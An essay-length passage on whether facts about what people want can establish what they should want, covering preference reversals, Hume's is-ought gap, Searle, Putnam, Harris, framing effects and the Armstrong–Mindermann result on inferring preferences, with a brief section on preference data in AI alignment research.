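Sometimes there may be no settled preference to discover. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets like this one:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

Two bets, one safer and one riskier, pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the safer bet when asked which they would rather play, but put a higher price on the riskier one. Of 173 participants in the first experiment, 127 did this every time they had chosen the safer bet. Slovic and Lichtenstein argue that people use different methods to answer the two questions. In their account, someone setting a price starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it too little, while someone choosing gives more weight to her chances of winning.

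The result has replicated well. Lichtenstein and Slovic found it again among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott expected to explain it away, but they reproduced it in 1979 with real payoffs. This result and related findings, such as the effects of presenting the same outcome as a gain or a loss, led the behavioural economists Colin Camerer and George Loewenstein, whom Licht quotes, to call preferences "often ill-defined" and "highly malleable".

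Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, go further and suggest that people have no common scale for comparing everything they care about. They imagine a university choosing between two job candidates. One scores 62 on a measure of how often other researchers cite her work and 4 out of 10 for teaching, and the other scores 40 and 7. Walasek and Brown think that no general "academic quality" determines how much a point for teaching is worth in citations, so the committee has to decide whether it is hiring for citations or teaching. They admit that this is hard to prove, and rest their case on the number of puzzling findings it would explain. A committee could adopt a formula for weighing the two scores, but it might be inventing the weights.

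A gambler who chooses one bet but prices the other higher has to change either her choice or her price if she wants to be consistent. The experiment gives her no reason to trust one over the other, and comparing the bets' average winnings doesn't help because they are almost identical.

### Should psychologists grade people's thinking?

Psychologists often call such reversals errors or biases, which suggests that people ought to think differently. In *Subtracting “ought” from “is”*, Elqayam and Evans (2011) argue that basic research on reasoning should drop such verdicts. They oppose the view that people's thinking should conform to a formal system such as logic or probability theory, and that psychologists should judge it by that standard.

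The main example is a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show A, G, 3 and 7, and the rule is that every card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The task is to pick the cards you must turn over to find out whether the rule is true. By the standard logical analysis, the answer is A and 7, because only an A without a 3 could break the rule. About 10% of people choose these two cards.

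Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater defended the majority's choices as a good way to find out whether the 3s depend on the As. Keith Stanovich, in work he has since moved away from, treated the logical answer as the right standard because abler participants tended to give it. Elqayam and Evans object that both arguments infer what people ought to do from what they do. The same experiments can be used to support either the majority or the abler minority, so the data can't settle the dispute until someone decides whose answers should count.

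Elqayam and Evans recommend that psychologists work like linguists, who describe the grammar of dialects in which people say "I don't know nothing" without marking it wrong. They also think that grading people's reasoning as right or wrong has distorted research, leading psychologists to spend decades giving unfamiliar puzzles to untrained people instead of studying how lawyers and engineers learn to reason. They do allow norms in applied work, such as teaching probability to compulsive gamblers.

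In a reply published with the article, Oaksford and Chater deny that they ever drew an "ought" from data. They justify probability theory by arguments about consistency, such as proofs that someone who violates it can be led into bets that she is certain to lose overall. They use data to test whether people behave as the theory would recommend, given a certain goal. For example, if someone wants the shortest route through a set of towns, it is a matter of fact which route is shortest.

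Girotto points out that some errors are beyond dispute. In one experiment, people judged that a list contained more men than women when it had 19 men and 20 women. Foss argues that a purely descriptive account of intelligence is impossible, because intelligence is a competence, and to call something a competence is already to say that it does the organism some good. Buckwalter and Stich favour a descriptive psychology but warn against one step from "is" to "ought" that many philosophers accept. These philosophers hold that a set of rules is justified if it is in reflective equilibrium, meaning that people have adjusted the rules and their judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Buckwalter and Stich object that almost any rules could pass this test for somebody.

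Perhaps the most useful reply is from Fuller and Samuels, who argue that the attack works only against standards meant to hold regardless of a person's goals. A standard such as "reason in ways that tend to produce true beliefs" depends on a goal, and psychologists can check who meets it. This seems right about reasoning, since people who count the names on a list, for example, nearly always want the correct number. The reply is less helpful for wants, because the mountaineer and the assistant professor disagree with other people about which goals are worth having, and a standard that takes the goal as given cannot settle that disagreement.

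### Positive psychology

Positive psychologists study the good life directly but claim only to describe it. Martin Seligman, who launched the field in the late 1990s, wrote in *Authentic Happiness* (2002) that its job is to report the consequences of traits such as optimism and kindness, not to tell people to adopt them. For instance, psychologists would report that optimists are less often depressed but perhaps less realistic, and leave readers to decide what to do about it.

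The philosopher Kristján Kristjánsson, in *Virtues and Vices in Positive Psychology* (2013), doubts that positive psychology can keep to this. Its best-known product is Peterson and Seligman's (2004) classification of 24 "character strengths" under six virtues, including courage and justice. To call courage a virtue is to say that it is good to have, and Kristjánsson argues that psychologists who use such words should defend that judgement openly. He also complains that the list leaves out what Aristotle called practical wisdom, the ability to tell what a situation calls for. Without it, knowing that honesty and kindness are both strengths doesn't help someone choose between an honest answer and a kind one.

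One of Peterson and Seligman's criteria for a strength is that it contributes to the fulfilments that make up a good life, and nobody can apply that criterion without a view about which lives are good. Seligman therefore cannot easily reply that a "strength" is just a trait that many cultures praise, which would make the classification descriptive in the way that Schwartz's surveys are.

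## Can an "ought" follow from facts about what people want?

Robbins and Seligman both tried to keep their sciences descriptive, and a short argument seems to show that they had no choice:

1. Economics and psychology establish only facts about what people want, and about the causes and effects of their wanting it.
2. No set of purely factual premises entails a claim about what people should want.
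3. So economics and psychology, by themselves, entail no claim about what people should want.

The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks these sciences can prescribe on their own has to reject a premise. Critics have mostly attacked premise 2, which writers usually trace to Hume.

### What Hume wrote

David Hume ended *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), with a complaint about other moral philosophers. They begin by proving that God exists or making observations about human affairs, in sentences with "is" and "is not", and then suddenly every sentence has an "ought" in it. Hume wanted them to explain "how this new relation can be a deduction from others" that are entirely different from it.

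Philosophers still disagree about what Hume meant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant reading in the twentieth century was that nobody can validly infer an evaluative conclusion from purely factual premises, a thesis that R. M. Hare and others called Hume's Law. Some think he meant only that people can't prove moral claims the way they prove theorems, which leaves open whether facts can make them probable. Others think he meant that people could never have discovered virtue and vice by reasoning alone, without feelings of approval and disapproval.

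The preceding paragraph of the *Treatise* makes the dominant reading look too strong. Hume says that if you examine a wilful murder, you will find motives, passions and thoughts, but no vice until you look into yourself and find disapproval. When you call the murder vicious, he says, you mean only that your nature makes you feel blame at the thought of it. If so, a psychologist who measures disapproval is measuring vice, and facts about feelings yield moral conclusions with the help of a definition. In *Hume on Is and Ought*, Pigden concludes that Hume denied only that "ought" can be derived from "is" by *logic* alone, and that Hume himself used definitions to derive it. Pigden thinks the definitions are wrong, because a well-informed and impartial spectator might approve of something that is not a virtue.

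Premise 2 therefore needs to be tested against three possibilities. An "ought" might follow from facts by logic alone. If it doesn't, it might follow from facts together with the meanings of words. If that fails too, scientists might discover what goodness is, as they discovered what water is.

### Getting an "ought" from an "or"

In 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior, who had earlier defended Hume's Law, showed that logic alone can do it, at least in a sense. One of his examples begins with tea:

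- Tea is popular in England.
- So either tea is popular in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This is valid, because an "either–or" statement is true whenever one of its halves is true. You might object that the conclusion isn't really a moral claim. But then consider what happens when the same statement is a premise:

- Tea is not popular in England.
- Either tea is popular in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
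- So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This argument is also valid, and its conclusion is certainly a moral claim. If the either–or statement is moral, the argument that starts from the popularity of tea derives a moral conclusion from a fact. If the statement isn't moral, the argument that starts from the unpopularity of tea does. Woods and Maguire therefore call the simplest version of Hume's dictum "demonstrably false".

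Still, we can't learn how to treat New Zealanders from the popularity of tea. Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, explains why by replacing "ought to be shot" with "are hedgehogs". It follows just as well that either tea is popular in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. Pigden proved that if a non-logical expression appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in the premises, you can replace it throughout with any other expression of the same grammatical type, and the argument stays valid. So an argument's validity never depends on an "ought" that appears only in the conclusion.

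Pigden's proof treats "ought" as an ordinary word like "hedgehog", but some logicians think "ought" has a logic of its own. Gerhard Schurz proved a version that allows for this. In his version, you can replace whatever the "ought" applies to and the inference stays valid, so the inference from the fact about tea is just as valid with "New Zealanders ought to be pampered" as with "New Zealanders ought to be shot".

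*How to Prove Hume's Law* (Russell, 2022) offers a more general repair. It considers all the ways the world could be and marks some of them as ideal. "People ought to do X" is true if people do X in every ideal world. A set of claims is factual if changing which worlds count as ideal never makes it false, and a claim is normative if such a change can make it false. The paper proves that factual premises never entail a normative conclusion unless the facts guarantee the conclusion whichever worlds are ideal.

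The proof starts with true premises and a conclusion that would be false if different worlds were marked as ideal. Because the premises are factual, they stay true when the marking changes. The premises can therefore be true while the conclusion is false, so they do not entail it.

Prior's examples are not counterexamples to this version. If tea is popular in England, the either–or statement is true whatever is ideal, so it falls under the exception. If tea is not popular, the truth of the either–or statement depends on whether New Zealanders are shot in every ideal world, so the premises of the other argument were not purely factual.

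The exception also covers a more useful inference. Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can". If they are right, the fact that the worker cannot save 8% entails that it is not true that she ought to. In Russell's system the ideal worlds are all possible ones, so if she saves 8% in no possible world, she saves it in no ideal world. Economists can therefore rule out some prescriptions by showing that nobody could follow them. But if the worker could save either 3% or 8%, no facts about pensions or her wants will make "she ought to save 8%" true on every standard, so the facts alone don't entail it. The theorem therefore doesn't undermine premise 2 in the cases where someone needs advice.

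Hume's Law doesn't show that there are no truths about what people should want, or that values are not a kind of fact. Pigden (2025), reviewing Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*, points out that Russell proves parallel results about other subjects. Claims about the past don't entail claims about the future, with similar exceptions, and claims about particular things don't entail claims about everything. Nobody infers from the first result that there are no truths about the future.

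### Promises and duels

Some inferences depend on the meanings of words as well as on logic. We can infer from "Fritz is a bachelor" that Fritz has no wife because of what "bachelor" means. If the meaning of some descriptive word included an "ought" in the same way, we could infer an "ought" from a fact stated with that word.

The best-known attempt is by Searle, in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964):

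1. Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. In saying this, Jones made Smith a promise.
3. In making the promise, Jones took on an obligation to pay.
4. Jones has an obligation to pay.
5. Jones ought to pay.

Each step needs additional premises. To get from 1 to 2, for example, we have to add that Jones was not acting in a play. Searle claimed that none of these premises was evaluative.

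Judith and James Thomson objected to Searle's assumption that other things are equal. If Jones needs the money to save a relative from destitution, perhaps he ought not to pay Smith. Saying that no such consideration outweighs the promise looks like a moral judgement. This objection weakens Searle's argument but doesn't refute it, since he could still conclude that Jones ought to pay *if* nothing outweighs the promise, which is also a moral claim.

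Hare's reply, which Pigden develops, is a stronger objection. William Godwin, the eighteenth-century radical, held that promises create no obligations. If what you promised is right, you should do it anyway, and if it is wrong, you should not do it. His view is eccentric, but he did not misunderstand the word "promise", so the word's meaning can't include an obligation to keep promises. The meaning implies only that *according to the rules of promising* Jones ought to pay.

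Pigden illustrates the difference with duelling, a practice that has died out. When the Duke of Wellington was prime minister, Lord Winchelsea publicly accused him of plotting against Protestant liberties and refused to apologise, so Wellington challenged him to a duel. Steps just like Searle's lead to the conclusion that Winchelsea ought to have fought or apologised. That is true according to the rules of duelling, but plenty of people at the time knew the rules and still thought duelling barbaric.

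Searle's answer to cases like this one was that nobody can be under an obligation without having accepted it in some way, and Winchelsea had not accepted his. Pigden replies that people throughout history have thought they owed duties to parents and kings that they had never agreed to. Butchard and D'Amico (2018), in *Searle on Normativity and Institutional Metaphysics*, still defend part of Searle's approach. They stress that some rules create the activities they govern, which seems true of promising but is also true of duelling.

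Even if the derivation of an "ought" from a promise had succeeded, it would have given only limited help with claims about what people should want. A worker who prefers a holiday to a pension has not promised anyone anything, and wanting is not obviously an institution whose rules she has accepted.

### Could "good" be like "water"?

G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that we cannot get from facts to values by defining "good". If "good" meant "what we desire to desire", we could discover what is good by surveying second-order preferences. Such a survey might find that the worker wishes she cared more about her old age. In Moore's view, we could agree that she desires to desire this and still sensibly ask whether it is good. If the definition were correct, this question would make no more sense than asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore thought the question would stay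 open for every such definition, and concluded that goodness is a simple property outside the natural world.

Many philosophers now think that Moore moved too quickly from the meaning of the word "good" to the nature of goodness. For centuries, people understood the word "water" but could still wonder whether water was H2O, which it is. So an open question shows at most that two expressions differ in meaning, and they may still refer to the same thing. Pigden notes that goodness could likewise be identical to some natural property even if no dictionary would define it that way.

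If someone discovered such an identity, Hume's Law would still hold, but only technically. "There is H2O in the glass" doesn't logically entail "there is water in the glass" without the premise that water is H2O. Likewise, "this has natural property N" wouldn't entail "this is good" without the premise that goodness is N. But chemists discovered that water is H2O. If psychologists could discover that goodness is N, a prescriptive science would be possible, and premise 1 would understate what they can establish.

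It is unclear how they would do it. Chemists could look for what samples of water had in common because everyone agreed on the samples, but there is no similar agreement about examples of good lives. In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a harder problem. If the inhabitants of another planet used "water" for the clear liquid in their rivers, and that liquid was not H2O, we would say that their word means something different from ours. But if their use of "good" tracked a different natural property from ours, and they recommended things that we condemn, most of us would say that they *disagree* with us about what is good. If so, "good" doesn't work like "water", and finding out which property our use of the word tracks would not settle which of us is right. Some defenders of the identity distrust intuitions about imaginary planets, and they may have a point, but they have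 not yet proposed an identity that is nearly as widely accepted as that of water with H2O.

### Describing and evaluating at once

According to Premise 1, economists and psychologists establish only facts. This may overstate what they can establish about preferences, since a formal result shows that behaviour alone does not determine what a person prefers. Hilary Putnam objected to the premise for a different reason. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), he argued that facts and values are entangled, and his favourite example was the word "cruel". A historian who writes that a king was exceptionally cruel, and that his cruelty provoked rebellions, is describing the king and explaining the rebellions, but she is also criticising him.

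Hare answered examples like this by splitting the word's meaning into two parts. "Cruel" might combine a factual description, "causes deep suffering", with an expression of disapproval. Putnam replied that the description doesn't match what we call cruel. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible suffering but were not usually cruel. Someone who deliberately corrupts a gifted young person, so that the gift comes to nothing, may be very cruel without causing any obvious pain. Putnam concluded that you can't pick out the cruel acts unless you share, or can at least imagine sharing, the evaluation.

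One could improve the definition, perhaps by mentioning indifference to the victim, but Putnam could presumably find another exception. It isn't clear how much this proves, since nobody can define "chair" exactly in terms of shapes and materials either, and "chair" is not an evaluative word.

Description and evaluation are much easier to separate in the technical words that social scientists use. An economist who calls the worker "irrational" because her preferences run in a circle is both describing and criticising her, but he can say "intransitive" instead without losing any of his finding. Weber said that social scientists can also report value judgements without making them. Mongin compares this to an actor playing Hamlet, who makes no judgements about Denmark. A psychologist needs an opinion about a punishment only if she calls it cruel in her own voice.

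If Putnam is right about "cruel", and historians and psychologists cannot do without such words, then Premise 1 is false and some of their findings do support prescriptions. But they do so because the findings were already evaluative. Anyone who rejects the evaluation can refuse to use the word, as opponents of duelling refused to call a man dishonourable for declining to fight. Putnam would not have minded this much. He mainly opposed the idea that values are beyond rational argument, and he thought researchers could give good reasons for calling someone cruel. But they would need to give those reasons, and more measurements of the same kind may not be enough.

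He also extended the point about "rational" to science. Scientists rely on values even when establishing plain facts, because they prefer theories that are simple, coherent and reasonable. But these are values about what to *believe*. An economist can accept that she ought to prefer the simpler of two models of saving without any view on whether people should save.

### Sam Harris's science of morality

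The neuroscientist Sam Harris tries to show that science can do what the numbered argument rules out. In *The Moral Landscape* (2010), he argues that questions about values are questions about the well-being of conscious creatures, which depends on facts about brains and societies that scientists can study. He compares the possible ways of living to a landscape where the peaks are the greatest well-being and the valleys are the worst misery. He thinks there may be many peaks, but that there are right and wrong answers about how high a given point is.

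One of his examples is corporal punishment in American schools. Written out, the reasoning is something like this:

- Beating schoolchildren makes them, and everyone else concerned, worse off.
- We should want whatever makes conscious creatures better off.
- So we should want schools to stop beating children.

Psychologists can gather evidence for the claim about the effects of beating once they have settled how to measure well-being. The middle line is the bridge premise. Harris did not derive it from brain scans, and it isn't obvious that anyone could. It also leaves much undecided, including whether a large gain for some people can make up for a small loss to others who are already badly off.

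Critics have focused on that line. In 2013 Harris offered a prize for the best short refutation of the book. The winner, the philosopher Ryan Born, argued that Harris's science assumes answers to the basic questions of ethics instead of providing them. Someone who thinks that justice or knowledge matters even when it makes nobody better off could accept all of Harris's data and still reject his conclusions.

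Harris answers that every science presupposes something. Physicists can't prove to people who don't respect evidence that they should, and doctors can't prove that health is worth having, but nobody calls physics or medicine unscientific for that reason. He also asks the reader to imagine a world in which every conscious creature suffers as much as it can for as long as it can. He argues that if the word "bad" applies to anything, it applies to that world.

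The comparison with medicine is a good one, but it supports the critics. Doctors seldom have to defend the value of health because their patients nearly always want it. But suppose a dying novelist refuses a drug that would give her six more months but leave her too confused to finish her book. Her doctors can use medical research to predict what the drug will do, but not to decide whether the book is worth six months of life. The world of universal misery doesn't help with cases like hers either. Nearly everyone will agree that it is bad, and should agree that well-being matters, but it doesn't follow that *only* well-being matters. A person who also cares about justice or knowledge can condemn that world as firmly as Harris does.

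Harris uses "science" broadly, to include careful reasoning about facts in general, so part of the dispute is about what the word means. If philosophical argument for the bridge premise counts as science, perhaps science can establish the premise. Economics and psychology, as people now practise them, would still need to take it from outside their fields.

### Counting for without proving

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that facts about what people want don't *entail* claims about what they should want. The fact that bread has always nourished people doesn't entail that it will nourish them tomorrow, but it is excellent evidence that it will. On the more modest reading of Hume, facts about wants could likewise be evidence for claims about what people should want.

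Suppose the worker learns that most people who saved 3% wish, at seventy, that they had saved more. It doesn't follow that she should save more, because they may be unusual, or may have forgotten how much they enjoyed their holidays. But it would be strange for her to say their regret has no bearing on her decision. If she learned that people regret saving too much just as often, that would count against saving more.

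The argument from regret still needs a bridge premise, since regret counts in favour of saving only if people's regrets are some guide to what was good for them. Surveys of regret can't establish this premise by themselves. But it is a much weaker assumption than Harris's. It allows for exceptions, and people can accept it while disagreeing about whether a good life consists of pleasure, satisfied preferences or something else.

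## Why choices alone do not settle what is better for the chooser

If people's regrets can be evidence of what was good for them, their choices presumably can be too, and economists have far more records of choices. But the same choice can have different explanations. When the worker leaves her pension form blank, she may not want a pension, she may hate paperwork, or she may trust her employer's default. Researchers in economics and computer science have worked out how much an observer must assume before her behaviour is evidence for one of these explanations over the others.

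### When the wording changes the choice

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine that a disease would kill 600 people unless the authorities acted, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read the programmes' outcomes described as lives saved, and another group of 155 read them described as deaths.

| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | 1/3 chance that all 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will (28%) |
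| Deaths | 400 people will die (22%) | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that all 600 will (78%) |

Both certain programmes leave 200 people alive and 400 dead, and the two gambles are also equivalent. Nobody contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one wording. But if the two groups were alike, at least 50% of people (72% minus 22%) would choose the certain programme under one wording and the gamble under the other.

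Guilhem Lecouteux and Ivan Mitrouchev use this experiment in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* (2026), where they argue that economists can't say which option is better for such a person without relying on values of their own. Their framework starts with frames, features of a choice that affect what a person chooses but that the economist assumes don't matter to her welfare. A context is a particular combination of frames, such as "described in deaths, on a rainy Monday". They write x C_γ y if she chooses x over y in context γ, and x ≻_γ y if x is better for her than y in that context. They call ≻_γ her normative preference, the ranking she ought to satisfy for the sake of her own welfare. Economists can observe C_γ but not ≻_γ, so they need some condition that connects them. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev discuss three:

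- Normative individualism: x is better for her than y only if she would choose x over y in at least one context, and it is certainly better if she would choose x over y in every context.
- Normative context-independence: what is better for her does not vary with the context, so ≻_γ is the same for every γ.
- Consumer sovereignty: in each context, whatever she would choose is better for her, so ≻_γ is the same as C_γ.

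If her choices never vary with the context, economists don't have to decide between these principles. Suppose she would choose the holiday over the roof repair in every context. Individualism then implies that the holiday is better for her in every context. The same reasoning applies to every other pair of options, so what is better for her doesn't vary, as context-independence requires, and always matches what she chooses, as sovereignty requires.

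Someone who switches in the disease problem chooses the certain programme when a leaflet gives the number of people saved, and the gamble when it gives the number who die. According to consumer sovereignty, each programme is better for her in the context where she chooses it. Context-independence rules this out, so an economist has to give up one of the two principles. Individualism can't settle which programme is better for her, because she chooses each in some contexts but neither in all of them. An economist who keeps context-independence can conclude only that one of the person's choices was a mistake, and needs a theory of error to say which.

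The disease threatens other people, so "better" in that example doesn't mean better for the chooser. But the worker's pension choices have the same structure, and they affect her. By doing nothing, she takes 0% over 3% at one firm and 3% over 0% at the other. If consumer sovereignty holds, each rate is better for her at the firm where she gets it. Some economists, including Robert Sugden, would rather respect such shifting choices than correct them.

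One might try to merge her choices by giving each context a vote. Suppose she ranks the uses of her bonus differently at different times:

- On a calm morning: pension, repair, holiday.
- On payday: holiday, pension, repair.
- On a tired evening: repair, holiday, pension.

The pension beats the repair in two contexts out of three, the repair beats the holiday in two, and the holiday beats the pension in two, so majority voting produces a cycle. Other voting rules have problems too. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can satisfy all four of these conditions: it always produces a complete and transitive ranking, it puts x above y whenever all the rankings do, it orders each pair using only how the rankings order that pair, and no single ranking always determines the result. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev point out that the same conditions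 can be applied to one person's rankings in different contexts.

The condition against dictators is hard to give up among citizens but easier to give up within one person, who might be glad for the choices she makes on calm mornings to override those she makes on tired evenings. Someone then has to judge which contexts deserve that authority, and counting her choices won't help them decide.

The economist also makes a judgement in deciding what counts as a frame. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev imagine a voter who supports a politician called Smith, partly for his centrist programme and partly because Smith's name is all over social media. The voter doesn't realise that this publicity has influenced him, or that Smith's team has artificially boosted it. An economist might say that the publicity shouldn't have affected the vote and that the voter should have taken the manipulation into account. But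 if the voter learned of the manipulation, he might think it was ordinary campaigning. Similarly, in the disease problem, a reader might take "200 people will be saved" to leave the fate of the other 400 open, in which case the wording would have changed the option itself.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev propose a weaker version of sovereignty, which they call consumer autonomy. On this view, economists should not automatically trust a choice influenced by frames the person doesn't know about. Knowing about the frames isn't enough to make the choice trustworthy, since a smoker may understand exactly what triggers her craving and wish that it didn't.

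### Opposite wants, same behaviour

Even consistent choices can be explained in ways that disagree completely about what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), while working on machines that learn what people want by watching them.

A person's policy, π, is the full description of what she would do in every situation. An explanation of her policy combines a reward function, R, and a planner, p, neither of which anyone observes. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much she wants it. The planner turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. The explanation fits if the planner turns the reward function into her policy, or p(R) = π.

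They show that *every* reward function fits every policy. Whatever R is, we can define a planner that ignores R and always produces π. This sounds like a trick, but a less artificial construction also causes trouble. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

A woman who hates holidays and always does what she wants least would behave exactly like a rational woman who loves holidays. Of the four explanations of the worker's blank form, the last three are of a kind that can be constructed for anyone's behaviour.

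| What she wants | How she acts on it | Was leaving the form blank a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| A decent pension | Sensibly, except that she puts off paperwork | Yes |
| To do exactly what she does in each situation | Perfectly | No |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does in each situation | By always picking the worst action | Yes, like everything else she does |
| Nothing | She does the same whatever she wants | No |

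Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. Asking her wouldn't help either, because her answers are part of her behavior. A woman who wanted no pension but always said the opposite of what she wanted could also tell a colleague that she ought to save 8%.

Economists can stretch or shift utility numbers without changing the ranking of options. The ambiguity in inferring a reward function from choices is worse, because it can reverse the ranking. Armstrong and Mindermann also use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how badly a machine could do when trying to help the chooser. Whatever the machine did, its loss would be at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function compatible with everything it had seen.

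### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this principle doesn't rule out the theory that a woman perversely does whatever she hates, though we might expect it to.

They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. You can turn a program for any planner and reward function that fit into a program for the policy by adding a short instruction to apply one to the other, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. You can also turn a program for the policy into the second explanation in the table by adding a short instruction to give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then pick the action with the highest number. The last two explanations need only similar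 additions, so all three are about as simple as an explanation of her behaviour can be.

Reversing an explanation, from (p, R) to (−p, −R), takes little more than adding two minus signs, so the length of the shortest program for the pair, K(p, R), changes by at most a small constant. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether she wants a pension or wants to avoid one.

The sensible explanation in the first row probably does worse, because it has to specify how large her biases are. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. To separate a buyer's wants from this bias, someone would have to say how much of each price came from the digits, and her behaviour shows only the price. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part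 of their conclusion but do not prove it. One of their reasons is that people disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds about it when they hear an argument.

The proof also has limits. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is one character long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that operations like reversing a sign have short programs, but nobody has settled which languages are reasonable. Their proof also allows the planner to be any function, however strange.

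Their result also covers only behaviour, and an observer who could look inside someone's head might do better. In their example, Alice has a very strong poker hand and stays in while Bob bets confidently. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. These two reward functions are exact opposites. If we could see whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob's manner, we would know which she had. But we would first have to know which of her brain states were about the cards, and that is again a problem of interpretation.

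Rational people may also hide what they want. According to *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* (2014), if a person may care about what an observer learns from her choices, any behaviour is consistent with any preferences over the goods themselves. For example, she might want a book about debt but not buy it because the shop keeps records.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of Hume's problem about "is" and "ought". This seems only partly right. Whether the worker wants a pension is a fact about her, and they prove that her behaviour doesn't determine it. Even if someone discovered her reward function, it would still be an open question whether she *should* want what it rewards.

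### Preference data in AI research

The theorem came out of research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values. In a common method, people choose between two answers from an AI model, and developers train the model to give more answers like the chosen ones. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 and found that 79% neither defined nor described values and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. They conclude that alignment researchers have adopted a narrow theory of value from economics, often without saying so.

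Some of this is unsurprising, because they looked only at work that cited four influential papers on training AI with human feedback. They also found some papers hard to classify. Pairs of readers agreed about 85% of the time on whether a paper treated values as preferences, but only about half the time on whether it treated values as fixed.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a preference for one answer over another doesn't show the reason for it. Someone may pick an answer because it is honest or because it flatters her, and a developer who doesn't know which can't predict what she would endorse in a new case. They think that people construct preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty, and that these values may not have a common scale. They would rather align an AI system with standards suited to its role, such as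 those of a good assistant. The people concerned would have to negotiate and agree on these standards.

### Kolmar's case against neutrality

Some economists hope to measure welfare from behaviour without assuming anything about what people should value. Kolmar (2026), in *The Hidden Objectivism of Revealed-Preference Welfare Economics*, argues that this is impossible, because behaviour leaves at least five things open:

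- How to divide up the options. In the disease problem, an economist has to decide whether "200 saved" and "400 dead" are one option or two.
- The domain of her preferences. The woman who would pay £50 for a distant bypass has preferences about other people's lives, and someone has to decide whether they count towards her own welfare.
- The choice rule, which connects her preferences with what she does, much like Armstrong and Mindermann's planner.
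- The "social technology", or the arrangements that connect what people do with what they get. A commuter stuck in traffic may wish that everyone took the bus, but that isn't something she can choose.
- How preferences relate to experience. The mountaineer gets what she wants at the summit and may enjoy little of it.

Kolmar adds a sixth problem, that people often choose things they have never experienced. A worker of thirty has never been retired.

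An economist can settle each of these by making an assumption, but Kolmar argues that some of the assumptions needed will be about what people ought to care about. He concludes that no version of the theory can be both definite enough to rank people's welfare and neutral about what is worth caring about.

Economists who infer welfare from choices usually think of themselves as subjectivists, who hold that what is good for a person depends on her own attitudes. Kolmar also argues that their assumptions make them objectivists in practice, committed to claims about what is good for a person regardless of her attitudes.

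It is harder to accept the further claim that pensions or long lives are good even for people who would never want them. Suppose an economist treats the wording of the disease problem as irrelevant because most people, when they see both versions side by side, say that the wording shouldn't matter. The economist isn't neutral, because this gives some of those people's attitudes authority over others, but the judgment that wording is irrelevant still depends on attitudes. A subjectivist can therefore admit to a view about which attitudes count without accepting the further claim.

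### How far do weak premises go?

One could accept all this and not be very worried. Any inference from behaviour to welfare needs premises, but so does any inference from instrument readings in physics. If an economist's premises are weak enough for nearly everyone to accept, perhaps it is enough to state them and carry on. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* rejects the objection that such theories rest on dubious normative commitments, and a commitment can be normative without being dubious. Armstrong and Mindermann are hopeful too. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and they often agree, so they must share some assumptions. A machine given a few of these might be able to learn the rest from data.

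Weak premises can be enough to infer preferences that a person's choices have not directly revealed. In the first week of the bread and milk example, the shopper's choice revealed a weak preference for four loaves and two bottles over two loaves and four bottles. If we combine that choice alone with the premises that she prefers more of a good to less and that her preferences are transitive, it follows that she prefers five loaves and two bottles to two loaves and four bottles, although she has never had to choose between them. But that choice and these premises do not settle whether she prefers five loaves and two bottles to three loaves and four bottles. Chambers and Echenique use premises of this kind to assess whole policies, and show how data on purchases can rule out some claims that a policy's winners could compensate its losers.

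An economist who says that the basket of goods a shopper prefers is better for her must also assume that she judges well what is good for her. This assumption seems safe when she is buying bread.

Weak premises settle less in the disease problem. Nearly everyone would presumably choose a programme that saves 200 people for certain over one that saves 100 for certain, however the options were worded. If so, normative individualism is enough to rank the first programme above the second, but not to rank the certain 200 against the gamble, which is the choice people need help with.

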